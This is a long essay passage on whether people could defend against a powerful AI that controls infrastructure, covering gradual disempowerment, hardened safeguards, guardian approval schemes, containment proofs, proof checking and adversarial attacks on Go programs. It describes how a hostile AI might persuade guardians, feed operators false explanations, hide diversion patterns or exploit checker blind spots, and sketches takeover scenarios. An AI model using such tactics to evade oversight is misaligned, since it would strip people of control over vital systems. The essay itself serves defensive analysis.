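Governments paid for mass schooling partly because they needed skilled workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this reason would weaken if AI did those jobs. Pupils would also have less reason to learn a skill they expected a machine to take over.

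AI can also affect learning much sooner. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of full answers, and a third group had only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised pupils' marks by 48%, and the hints raised them by 127%. Then everyone took an exam without AI. Compared with pupils who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower, and those who had received hints scored about the same.

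A later trial by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi (2025) was more encouraging. It gave 165 pupils in British secondary schools help from either a human tutor or an AI whose messages a human tutor checked. Pupils helped by the AI solved about 66% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for those helped by a human tutor. The trial did not take the AI away after long use, so it does not show whether pupils came to depend on it.

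The results of the two trials are compatible, since pupils learned less when the AI did the exercise for them and learned well when it made them think. Schools can therefore choose tools that do not create this dependence, but a pupil with homework to finish may prefer a chatbot that gives the answer. Both trials were short compared with a whole education, and neither studied the adults who would have to run a power station, whose skills may fade in a similar way.

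### Noticing a problem and agreeing to act

Media and schools matter to defence because people have to recognise a problem and agree on a response before they can resist. Suppose the AI that runs a region's water supply sends 2% more of it to data centres each year. The taps still work and the bills barely change. A journalist could find the pattern in the company's records, but residents would still have to see the article, understand the figures and believe them. If their news feeds rank articles by how long they hold people's attention, hardly anyone may see this one, even though no AI has tried to hide it.

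Residents would also have to tell true claims from false ones. In the experiments with debaters and fundraisers, how strongly people felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. An AI that supplied the water company's replies could give residents dozens of reasons not to worry that would be hard for them to check.

Even so, people can react without a correct diagnosis. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that people act on their interpretation of events, and that this can change what happens. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise set off strikes, bans or political conflict long before AI could do most people's jobs. Jedlička calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

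### Whether people would reverse course

Jedlička's main objection to gradual disempowerment is that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but few in which a loss provokes resistance. Resistance has been common in history. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI in film and television.

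Owners and courts have changed course too. Elon Musk admitted in 2018 that Tesla had automated its car production too much. In 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecoms companies store data about their customers for up to two years. Danaher cites that ruling to show what privacy concerns can achieve, but notes that people have paid less attention to whether they can understand algorithmic decisions.

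The reply is that most of these people still had something to bargain with. Film studios needed writers, and Tesla had workers who could replace its robots. In the power company example, a strike would have worked at the first step and failed at the third. The machine-breakers had less to bargain with, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. Past reversals are therefore good evidence that people can stop early handovers, but weaker evidence that they can stop late ones. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments with AI-run police and surveillance could put down protests before they grew.

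Jedlička expects conflict to come earlier, while people still have influence. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled and may organise better than weavers could. But AI would also have human defenders. Jedlička describes a possible bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of employees, suppliers and investors whose income depends on the technology. Either side could win, so the prospect of conflict makes gradual disempowerment less certain but doesn't rule it out.

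Differences between countries may also slow the process. Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently and are adopting it at different speeds. Christiano expects a country that holds back to fall behind economically and militarily. That may be true over decades, but in the meantime such a country would still have engineers who could run a grid, and it would show other countries that they could hold back too.

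Early warning would help most. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. Voters and regulators could act on these figures while control was still easy to take back.

Another objection is that people can depend completely on a tool without being ruled by it, as cities do with electricity. The comparison fails when an AI chooses the goals, such as a waterworks' targets, and people can no longer change those goals or replace the AI.

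Kaczynski's remark that turning the machines off would amount to suicide overlooks that they could be replaced. A town that depends on its water supply could switch off one controller and keep its water if it had a second, interchangeable one. But the second controller would help little if both ran on the same company's model, or if only an AI could judge which of them served the town better.

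## The view that people could hold out

People who think humanity could hold out usually accept that a superintelligence would plan better than any person, but they doubt that this would be enough. An AI would still have to obey the laws of physics, and it would need power stations, spare parts and, for now, people to install the parts. The preparations societies already make for storms and accidents might also help against a failing AI, and other AIs might side with people.

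### Limits on any intelligence

An AI needs energy to affect the world. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that it would therefore need an industry full of equipment to extract that energy, and that its engines would have the same maximum efficiency as anyone else's. A commenter under *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* noted that an AI could still be far more capable than people within such limits. The limits help people only if they block something the AI needs to win.

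The time that experiments take may be one limit on an AI. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that an AI inventing a new weapon would also have to wait for test results, however clever it was.

Luuk models research as a series of tests, in which a fraction *r* of the available ideas would work. An agent picks the best idea with probability *β*, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. The chance that a test succeeds is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. If one idea in ten would work, an agent with *β* = 0.9 succeeds in 91% of its tests and an agent with *β* = 0.1 succeeds in 19%, so the cleverer agent advances 4.8 times as fast. However rare good ideas become, the cleverer agent's advantage cannot exceed a factor of nine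 (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

Compulsory approvals reduce the advantage further. Suppose a clever agent needs 10 days for a project and a slower one needs 90. If both must also wait 20 days for permission, they take 30 and 110 days, and the clever agent's advantage falls from 9 times to 3.7 times. In Luuk's simulation of digital work, where tests are quick, adding approvals cut the advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

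The ceiling assumes that intelligence improves the choice of tests but never makes a test faster or more informative, yet good experimenters often improve tests in these ways. Luuk accepts that the argument is weaker in purely digital settings, such as automated money transfers. An AI that runs critical infrastructure also may not need to invent anything. Luuk uses "disaster waiting to happen" for cases like this, where the dangerous equipment already exists and only a thin layer of authorisation protects it. The model therefore supports withholding control from an AI more strongly than it supports expecting people to survive once the AI has control.

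### RAND's hypothesis about safeguards

In 2025 Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's extinction study, and Chad Heitzenrater proposed a more direct use of these limits in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. They suggest that engineers could build safeguards that rely on things even a superintelligence cannot do, because of the limits of computation, information theory and physical action. They do not promise perfect protection, but a good safeguard would make an attack slow, resource-intensive and likely to attract attention, which would give people time to respond.

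Their example has two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As they assume greater and greater abilities for AIvan, ending with the invention of new physics, Alice and Bob add four layers of protection:

- They move their secret keys offline, where AIvan cannot reach them through a network.
- They put their equipment inside a Faraday shield, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.
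- They use post-quantum encryption, which cryptographers design to withstand quantum computers.
- They switch to a one-time pad, a truly random key as long as the message, which they never reuse.

Ordinary encryption already makes guessing the key hopeless. *Governable AI* (2025) gives the example of a 256-bit key, which has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. A billion machines each trying a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^42 years to try them all. But AIvan might steal the key, or it might find a shortcut, because nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind most encryption are hard.

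A one-time pad removes the worry about shortcuts. If Alice encrypts the word OPEN, one possible key turns the coded letters back into OPEN and another turns them into SHUT. Both keys are equally likely, so AIvan can't work out from the coded letters which word Alice sent, however intelligent it is. Alice and Bob still have to deliver the pad by hand and keep it secret. They also need a separate way to check who sent a message, because if AIvan already knew the message was OPEN, it could change the coded letters so that Bob read SHUT.

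The example also assumes that AIvan is an outsider. If an AI runs the dam that Alice wants to close, it doesn't need to intercept her message because it receives it directly. Encryption could still protect a conversation between two engineers about how to take back the dam, if they had equipment the AI did not control.

Defenders also face mathematical limits. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no automatic guardrail can block every program that behaves in a given dangerous way while letting all the others run. A list of banned programs also fails, because infinitely many programs behave the same way. Defenders can get around this by accepting false alarms. For example, a guardrail could allow only a few programs that engineers had checked and block everything else.

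### Several guardians

An AI could also persuade someone to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion may not work and may expose the attacker. They add that defenders can make it harder by requiring several people to agree.

Suppose five guardians must all approve before an AI can take over a region's power stations, and each has a 0.3 chance of yielding to its persuasion. If they decide independently, the chance that all five yield is 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. If the AI sends all five the same message, and whatever persuades one persuades the others, the chance is 0.3, more than 120 times as high.

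Real guardians would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI finds a message that works on everyone, such as a convincing fake emergency, and that the guardians otherwise decide independently. Then the chance that all five yield is at least 10%, however rarely each would yield on their own. Adding a sixth guardian would hardly help. Choosing people with different employers, training and sources of information would help more, because one message would be less likely to persuade them all.

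Guardians can also raise the alarm. If each guardian who refuses has an even chance of reporting the attempt, each of the five reports it with probability 0.35. The chance that nobody does is 0.65^5, or about 12%, so the AI would probably expose itself by trying. This advantage disappears if the reports travel over a network that the AI controls.

Requiring all five guardians to agree can delay approval of something urgent and legitimate. If each can be reached 95% of the time, all five are available only 77% of the time. If any three are enough, that many are available 99.9% of the time, but the chance that the AI persuades enough of them rises from 0.2% to 16%, even if they decide independently.

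The best-known tests of whether people could resist an AI's persuasion are Yudkowsky's AI-box games, which began in 2002. He played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk a volunteer gatekeeper into releasing it. The gatekeeper could win simply by refusing until time ran out. Yudkowsky won three of the five games and did not publish the conversations.

Five games are too few to establish a reliable success rate. Even if every game had the same odds, three wins out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Some people who expected to refuse did give in to another person, and a superintelligence might be more persuasive. But each game had a single gatekeeper, who was a volunteer rather than a trained operator with colleagues to consult, so the results are weak evidence of how five guardians would respond.

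### Objections to hardening the world

Critics of RAND's hypothesis object that human attackers have already defeated many of the safeguards it relies on. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site even though the system it attacked was air-gapped, or separated from outside networks. Encryption and Faraday shields fail if an insider hands over the key or opens the door. Limiting how much data an AI can send may not help much, because a harmful command can be very short.

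Vermeer and Heitzenrater could answer that the air gap still made the attack on Iran much harder. They set out to make attacks harder, so a single breach does not refute them. This answer is convincing where defenders can survive a breach and learn from it, but much weaker for nuclear weapons, where the first successful attack could kill millions.

The critics also doubt there would be enough time. Engineers would have to evaluate safeguards repeatedly, which could take years, and an AI's abilities might grow much faster than that. They add that too many things would need protection. An AI might kill 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, and frighten the rest into submission. To rule that out, people would have to secure weapons, laboratories, water supplies, food, nuclear plants and self-driving cars in every country. The critics still think hardening is worth trying, because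 it would protect people from any hostile AI, including one that a criminal had stripped of its safeguards.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater acknowledge that their hypothesis has yet to be formalised and tested. A test would need a precise statement of what the attacker cannot do. Cryptographers can use the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) finds it unclear what the equivalent would be for AI agents. Tests against current models could reveal weak safeguards, but a safeguard that passed them might still fail against a superintelligence. Nobody knows how independently trained guardians would decide if a very persuasive AI approached them all. The hypothesis is plausible for narrow tasks, such as protecting a key, but little evidence supports it for a whole power grid.

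### Power, parts and people

Even an AI that got past every safeguard would need somewhere to run. Gruetzemacher lists five things it would depend on to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. It might survive in one region with only some of these. For now, all five need human workers, who could refuse to help.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) works out how long this would protect people from an AI that did not care about them. In the model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources. In one example, AI makes each unit four times as productive in human hands, so people need a quarter of the stock to live as well as before, and keeping the human workforce going takes a fifth of it. A division that benefits both sides then exists only if the AI, working without people, would produce less than 75% of what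 it could produce with their help. Above that level, the AI would do better to keep everything.

People would have a second source of leverage if they could damage what the AI wanted. If the AI could reach 90% of full output without people, they would need to be able to destroy more than 15% of that output in a conflict to make a good bargain possible. If it could do without them completely, they would need to be able to destroy more than 25%. Even then, an AI with more bargaining power might push people below their old standard of living.

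Mohseni expects both kinds of leverage to shrink as AI becomes more capable, although this is an assumption rather than a result of the model. Robots that could build and repair data centres would make people less necessary, and a given amount of damage would matter less to an AI that produced more. The first kind of leverage could last if people always found new tasks that AI needed them for.

People would also have to use their leverage selectively. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that when AIs need people to restore them, this can favour behaviour that benefits people, but only while people restore the systems that behave well and not the others. Technicians who repaired every data centre regardless of how its AI behaved would give up this influence. The effect weakens as AIs learn to restore themselves.

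Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would have no reason to hurry once people had lost control, so it could wait until it no longer needed them. But a slow transition would also give people more time to act.

People can also depend on the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI but no workable alternative to it. If engineers cut the power to an AI that ran both the grid and the hospitals, patients might be harmed before the AI was affected. The outcome would depend partly on which side could last longer without the other, so people have a reason to keep equipment and skills that don't rely on the AI.

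### Resilience as ordinary policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will gain so much power quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people worked. They expect organisations to adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They recommend policies that make society more resilient whatever form the risks take. In a later guide to the essay, they explain that "normal" does not mean the effects will be small or predictable.

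AI's abilities have grown very quickly since then, so the argument now depends mainly on slow adoption. The evidence for that is mixed, because AI still mostly advises in power and water, but businesses are moving faster. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a survey of companies that already used AI, in which almost a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents but only one in five had a mature system for governing them.

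Jackson, a researcher at RAND, expects "normal AI accidents". The term adapts Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In complex systems, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling leaves little time to correct them. AI agents that act quickly and unpredictably could make both problems worse.

Many of Jackson's precautions are simple. People who let an AI agent manage their money could keep a separate account that the agent cannot access. A company could limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, so that it does not buy thousands of unwanted parts by mistake. Data centre operators could develop ways to isolate one customer's misbehaving AI without cutting off everyone else. Infrastructure operators could keep the ability to work without AI, even if that cost more.

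Jackson also argues that resilience can pay for itself. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI and gains $100 billion a year, but loses $90 billion a year to accidents. A second country adopts it three years later and takes better precautions, which make its losses 5% lower. The first country gains a net $10 billion a year and the second $14.5 billion, so the second catches up in total gains less than ten years after the first one started. If accidents cost the first country $102 billion a year, it would lose money while the second still made a profit.

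These figures are only illustrative, but they partly answer who would pay to harden infrastructure. A government may want fewer blackouts even if it doesn't believe that AI could kill everyone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) goes further and argues that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, however AI develops.

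Self-interest may still not produce enough protection. Jackson warns that a company may hesitate to invest in protection if failures at careless companies connected to it could still spread to it. An order limit or a spare bank account would protect against many faulty agents, but a hostile one could plan around it.

### Defence by other AIs

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, hopes that technology can favour defenders. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called for faster progress in areas such as cybersecurity, protection against pandemics and tools for checking information. In a later essay he objected that in *AI 2027*, a scenario that can end with AI killing everyone, the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve.

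Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is a more general version of this hope. If a rogue AI found a good way to gain power, loyal AIs of similar ability could copy it. A rogue AI that began with 10% of the world's computing power would then end up with roughly 10% of the influence. But people might be harder to defend than computers. They need food, clean air and a habitable planet, so a rogue AI could threaten things it did not need itself.

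The defenders would also have to be loyal, and their loyalty could not all depend on the same thing. If they were all copies of one model, a single flaw could turn them all against people, just as a single message could persuade all five guardians. AIs from different companies would offer better protection, though less of it if the companies had used similar data and training methods. People would also need a way to check the defenders' loyalty before an emergency.

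A defending AI that waits for human approval may be too slow to stop an attacker that doesn't, but if it acts without approval, people lose some of the control they wanted to keep. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that a defensive agent might learn that attacking works better than passive defence. Without proper human oversight, the two sides could then provoke each other into escalating cyberattacks with real-world consequences.

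At a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., players who faced an obviously rogue AI shut down AI servers around the world but still lost. It took them months to secure everything, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. They had also switched off every AI that might have helped them fight it. The players themselves judged who would win, so the result is weak evidence about a real conflict, but it shows a problem with any plan that relies on both a universal shutdown and defence by other AIs.

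## Whether people can defend against something they do not understand

An AI that could run a country's power, water and transport might well be incomprehensible, meaning that people could not follow how it reaches its decisions or what its actions are for, even if someone explained. People already defend themselves against many things they understand poorly, including diseases and one another, although some researchers think an incomprehensible AI would be impossible to control. Much depends on what people fail to understand about the AI, and on whether a defence needs that knowledge.

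### Workings, reasons and plans

Suppose the AI that manages a region's water lowers the level in one town's tower at 3 a.m. The staff might fail to understand three different things:

- The inner workings: how the billions of numbers inside the model turned sensor readings into that command.
- The reason: why the AI chose this tower at this hour, perhaps because it expects rain.
- The plan: what this command and thousands of others will achieve together, such as leaving the region short of water on a particular day.

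People can understand some things about an AI without understanding others. A town can learn why its mayor raised the water rates without knowing how the mayor's brain works. Waterworks staff might accept a good reason for each of a thousand commands from an AI and still miss their combined effect. They might also know the AI's goal but be unable to predict any of its steps, just as a chess champion's opponent knows that the champion intends to win but can't predict the moves.

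Different defences require people to understand different things. An operator who approves commands one at a time needs to know the reason for each command. An engineer who looks for a hidden goal before the AI goes into service may need to understand its inner workings. Someone who wants to stop a slow diversion of water needs to know either the plan or its effect on the reservoirs.

### Predicting a smarter agent

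Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, observed that authors struggle to write characters smarter than themselves. Anyone who tries to predict a smarter opponent faces the same difficulty. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI safety, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A person who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all of its moves.

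This rules out only exact and consistent prediction. A weak player can still guess some obvious moves, and can be almost certain that Deep Blue will win. *Vingean uncertainty*, a companion article, contrasts Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary program that picks its moves at random. When RandomBlue makes a strange move, its opponent can expect to win sooner, but an opponent who sees Deep Blue make one should suspect that the move is better than it looks. Operators who receive a strange command from a grid's controller face a harder problem, because they may not know whether the controller is broken or is responding to something they have missed.

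People can sometimes infer an AI's goal from the results of its actions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* suggests that they might be able to predict those results even if they cannot predict the actions themselves. For example, if a controller's puzzling commands have all led to more electricity going to data centres, people might expect the next ones to do the same. A hostile AI could hide the pattern by mixing in other commands, but that might slow it down.

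Extra intelligence also stops helping in very simple, closed settings. Anyone who knows the best moves in noughts and crosses can force a draw against any opponent.

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or sharply predict its abilities. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. An AI could be uncontainable even if it were less competent than people overall, because it might surprise them by searching among options they find hard to think about.

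A defence that relies on a complete list of the AI's options would therefore fail in any complicated setting, but some defences do not need one. Suppose an AI can set the target water level in each of ten towers to any tenth of a metre from 3.0 to 5.0. That gives 21 choices for each tower and 21^10, or about 17 trillion, combinations. Nobody could examine them one at a time, but if every tower's rim is at six metres and its pump reliably stops at the target, no combination makes a tower overflow.

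The same engineer might still overlook that ten pumps starting together could overload the local power supply. A limit protects against the harms its designers thought of, however the AI causes them. An AI that can also send emails, hire contractors and write software has far more ways to cause harms the designers did not think of.

### Explanations that people cannot use

People who cannot predict an AI might ask it to explain its decisions. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this will fail for some decisions of advanced AI. In his view, some will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible (unexplainability), and others will have an accurate explanation that no human can completely understand (incomprehensibility).

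One of his examples is a bank's AI that uses a hundred facts about each applicant to approve or refuse a loan. A full explanation would list all hundred facts and the network's weights for them, and would be useless to the applicant. The bank could instead name the two most important facts. The applicant could follow that explanation, but it would be inaccurate, because the other 98 facts also contributed and might have changed the result.

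Yampolskiy supports this with the theorem that no method can shorten every message without losing information. For example, there are eight messages of three binary digits but only seven shorter ones, even counting the empty message. At least two of the eight must share a shorter version, and nobody could tell which one it stood for. The theorem applies to explanations because a useful one has to be shorter than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision, which makes it a kind of lossless compression.

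The theorem proves that some messages can't be compressed, but it doesn't show that an AI's important decisions are among them. People can also do a lot with an incomplete explanation. A loan applicant, for example, may only want to know whether an extra £5,000 of income would have changed the decision, and the bank can find out by running the model again with the higher income.

Yampolskiy also compares explanations with proofs. A chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. The justification for a harder decision might be too long for anyone to read. Engineers can in principle rewrite a neural network as an enormous set of "if" statements, but people could read each line and still not understand the whole. He adds that some true mathematical statements have no proof, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. This last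 argument is weak because it treats decisions as mathematical conjectures, and he accepts that translating decisions into conjectures may not preserve their meaning.

False explanations are a more serious problem for defenders than long ones. Yampolskiy points out that an advanced AI could give people false explanations tailored to what each of them knows and can follow. A simple, convincing reason for lowering the water level in a tower might be worse than no reason, because it could stop the operator from climbing up to check.

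### What the halting-problem proof rules out

Another program might be able to check the AI, but not perfectly in every case, as Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no single method can do this correctly for every program and input.

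A short version of Turing's argument starts from the assumption that some method can tell, for any program, whether it stops or runs forever. Someone could then write a program that applies the method to its own code and does the opposite of the answer, so that it runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the method cannot exist.

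The proof about harm takes four steps:

1. Suppose a perfect harm-checker exists. For any program and input, it finishes in a finite time and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T that cannot itself affect the outside world. Write a new program that runs T and, if T stops, opens the gates of a dam above a town.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and does not harm them if T runs forever.
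4. Give the new program to the harm-checker. Its answer reveals whether T stops. This would work for every T, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Therefore, no harm-checker can be correct for all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude that no single procedure could contain it, which they define as blocking the AI whenever it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise.

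The theorem is sound, but it leaves defenders several options. Yampolskiy, who generally thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, notes in *On Controllability of AI* that the theorem applies only to arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, develops this objection. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers can check a particular program, especially if they wrote it to be easy to check. They could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

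Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this. They note that engineers use formal verification, a way of proving mathematically that a program behaves as required, in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. But they think it works only for restricted programs and inputs, and that people would want a superintelligence to tackle problems such as epidemics and poverty, which allow no such restrictions. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify an AI that serves as a general adviser to a government. The objection is weaker for an AI that runs a waterworks, because filling water towers does not require a general-purpose program.

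They illustrate how hard checking can be with the busy beaver, the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. Size here means the number of internal states. In 2021, nobody knew whether the best candidate of size five, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, could be beaten, because about 40 other programs seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the question with a computer-checked proof. People can therefore sometimes settle very hard cases, but this one took decades for a program with five states, and the difficulty grows without limit as programs get larger.

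Defenders can also refuse to run whatever they cannot check, accepting that they will reject some harmless programs. Suppose engineers receive 1,000 proposed control programs, of which 990 are harmless, and can prove that 900 of those are harmless. If they run only the 900, they lose 90 useful programs and admit none of the ten harmful ones. A town may accept that loss. Refusing a controller that already runs the pumps is much harder, because the town would have to shut it down.

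The alternative is a checker that makes occasional mistakes. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that its error rate could be arbitrarily small, but a low error rate may protect less against a hostile controller than a faulty one. If a checker misses 1% of harmful commands, a faulty controller that sends them at random will get about 1% of them through. A hostile controller that has found out which commands the checker misses can send only those, and all of them will get through.

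### Accepting a proof that nobody has read

People can sometimes rely on a result without understanding how it was reached. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines of code long, too many for any human to digest. A day later, the organisation that develops the Lean programming language expressed full confidence in the proof.

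People can use Lean to check a proof they do not understand, because a small part of the program, the kernel, checks every step against basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof leaves no step for a reader to fill in. The kernel is an ordinary program that follows rules. It has no built-in facts about prime numbers, and its checking does not depend on how the author came up with the proof.

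Hales learned the value of this from his own work. In 1998 he and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees could say only that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. Hales then led a project to check the proof by computer, which took about 20 work-years and finished in 2014. In 2026, AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

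People still have to understand what the computer has checked. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives two lines of Lean code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. A careless reader could mistake it for the theorem.

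Buzzard asks whether the code states the right theorem and whether it compiles, meaning a computer can process it without errors. The Spanish technology site Xataka, in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, reports the other two questions: whether the code proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Riemann proof passed all four checks. Its statement fits on one line and uses a definition already in Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written kernels accepted it, one of them in 28 minutes.

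Other proofs show how each check can go wrong:

- Of about 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, the code for around 38 did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did.
- Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem did not match the accompanying paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen still thinks that the code accurately reflects a solution.
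- To state the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, one project needed about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Lean itself has also failed. In July 2026 a researcher published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it passed the official kernel because of a bug, and an older version of the main independent checker because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after they received the bug report. Having two checkers still made it harder for the false proof to pass, since it had to exploit a separate bug in each. But the case also shows that defenders should not assume different checkers will fail independently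 when an AI can search for a proof that exploits bugs in both.

A few infrastructure problems suit this kind of checking. Engineers could define exactly what it means for a water tower never to overflow, and prove that a given controller, pump and pipe meet that definition. The proof would hold only if their description matched the equipment, so it would not help if a sensor had drifted or a pipe had burst. Nobody has defined as exactly what it means to run an economy for people's benefit, so a proof about that would be of little use even if every step were correct.

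Tests less exact than a mathematical proof can still help. Residents can have their tap water tested for lead without knowing how the treatment plant works. But a test covers only the samples people take and the substances they look for, whereas a proof covers every case its statement includes.

### Beating stronger players at Go and chess

Games offer evidence about opponents whose play people cannot match. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength, even though ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker.

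The attacking program won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

The weakness has been hard to fix. KataGo's developers trained it on examples of the attack, but it stayed vulnerable to variations. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different neural network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

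An AI can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that people can exploit without understanding its inner workings. But the researchers who found such a weakness in KataGo, a Go-playing program, had advantages that defenders of a power grid might lack. They could practise against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, losing a game did no harm, and KataGo could not change its play in response. People would have the best chance of finding such weaknesses if they kept a copy of the controller and attacked it in simulation long before an emergency.

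Chess shows that an advantage in resources can make up for a large gap in skill. If a grandmaster is rated 1,000 points below a program, the standard formula predicts that the grandmaster will score 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(1000/400)), or about 0.3%, of the available points. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against the program Komodo, which started each game without one of its knights. Smerdon won the match 5–1, a score of 83%.

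With smaller handicaps, such as a missing pawn, Komodo had beaten Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, by 2.5 to 1.5 in 2016. The advantage a human needs also grows as programs improve. Developers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games after giving up a knight.

Smerdon kept his extra knight because Komodo had no way under the rules to remove that advantage before the game. An AI that already ran a country's power stations and communications would start with more resources than its opponents. The chess results, like the physical limits on any intelligence, therefore support keeping resources out of an AI's control, but they offer little reassurance once people have handed those resources over.

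### Reading the inside of a model

The inner workings of AI systems may also become easier to understand. A language model contains many small units called neurons, each of which responds to certain patterns and contributes to the model's calculation. For years researchers believed that most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. Their best-known example, a neuron in an image-recognition program, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

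In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread this evidence. He thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a snail's shell. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With newer AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

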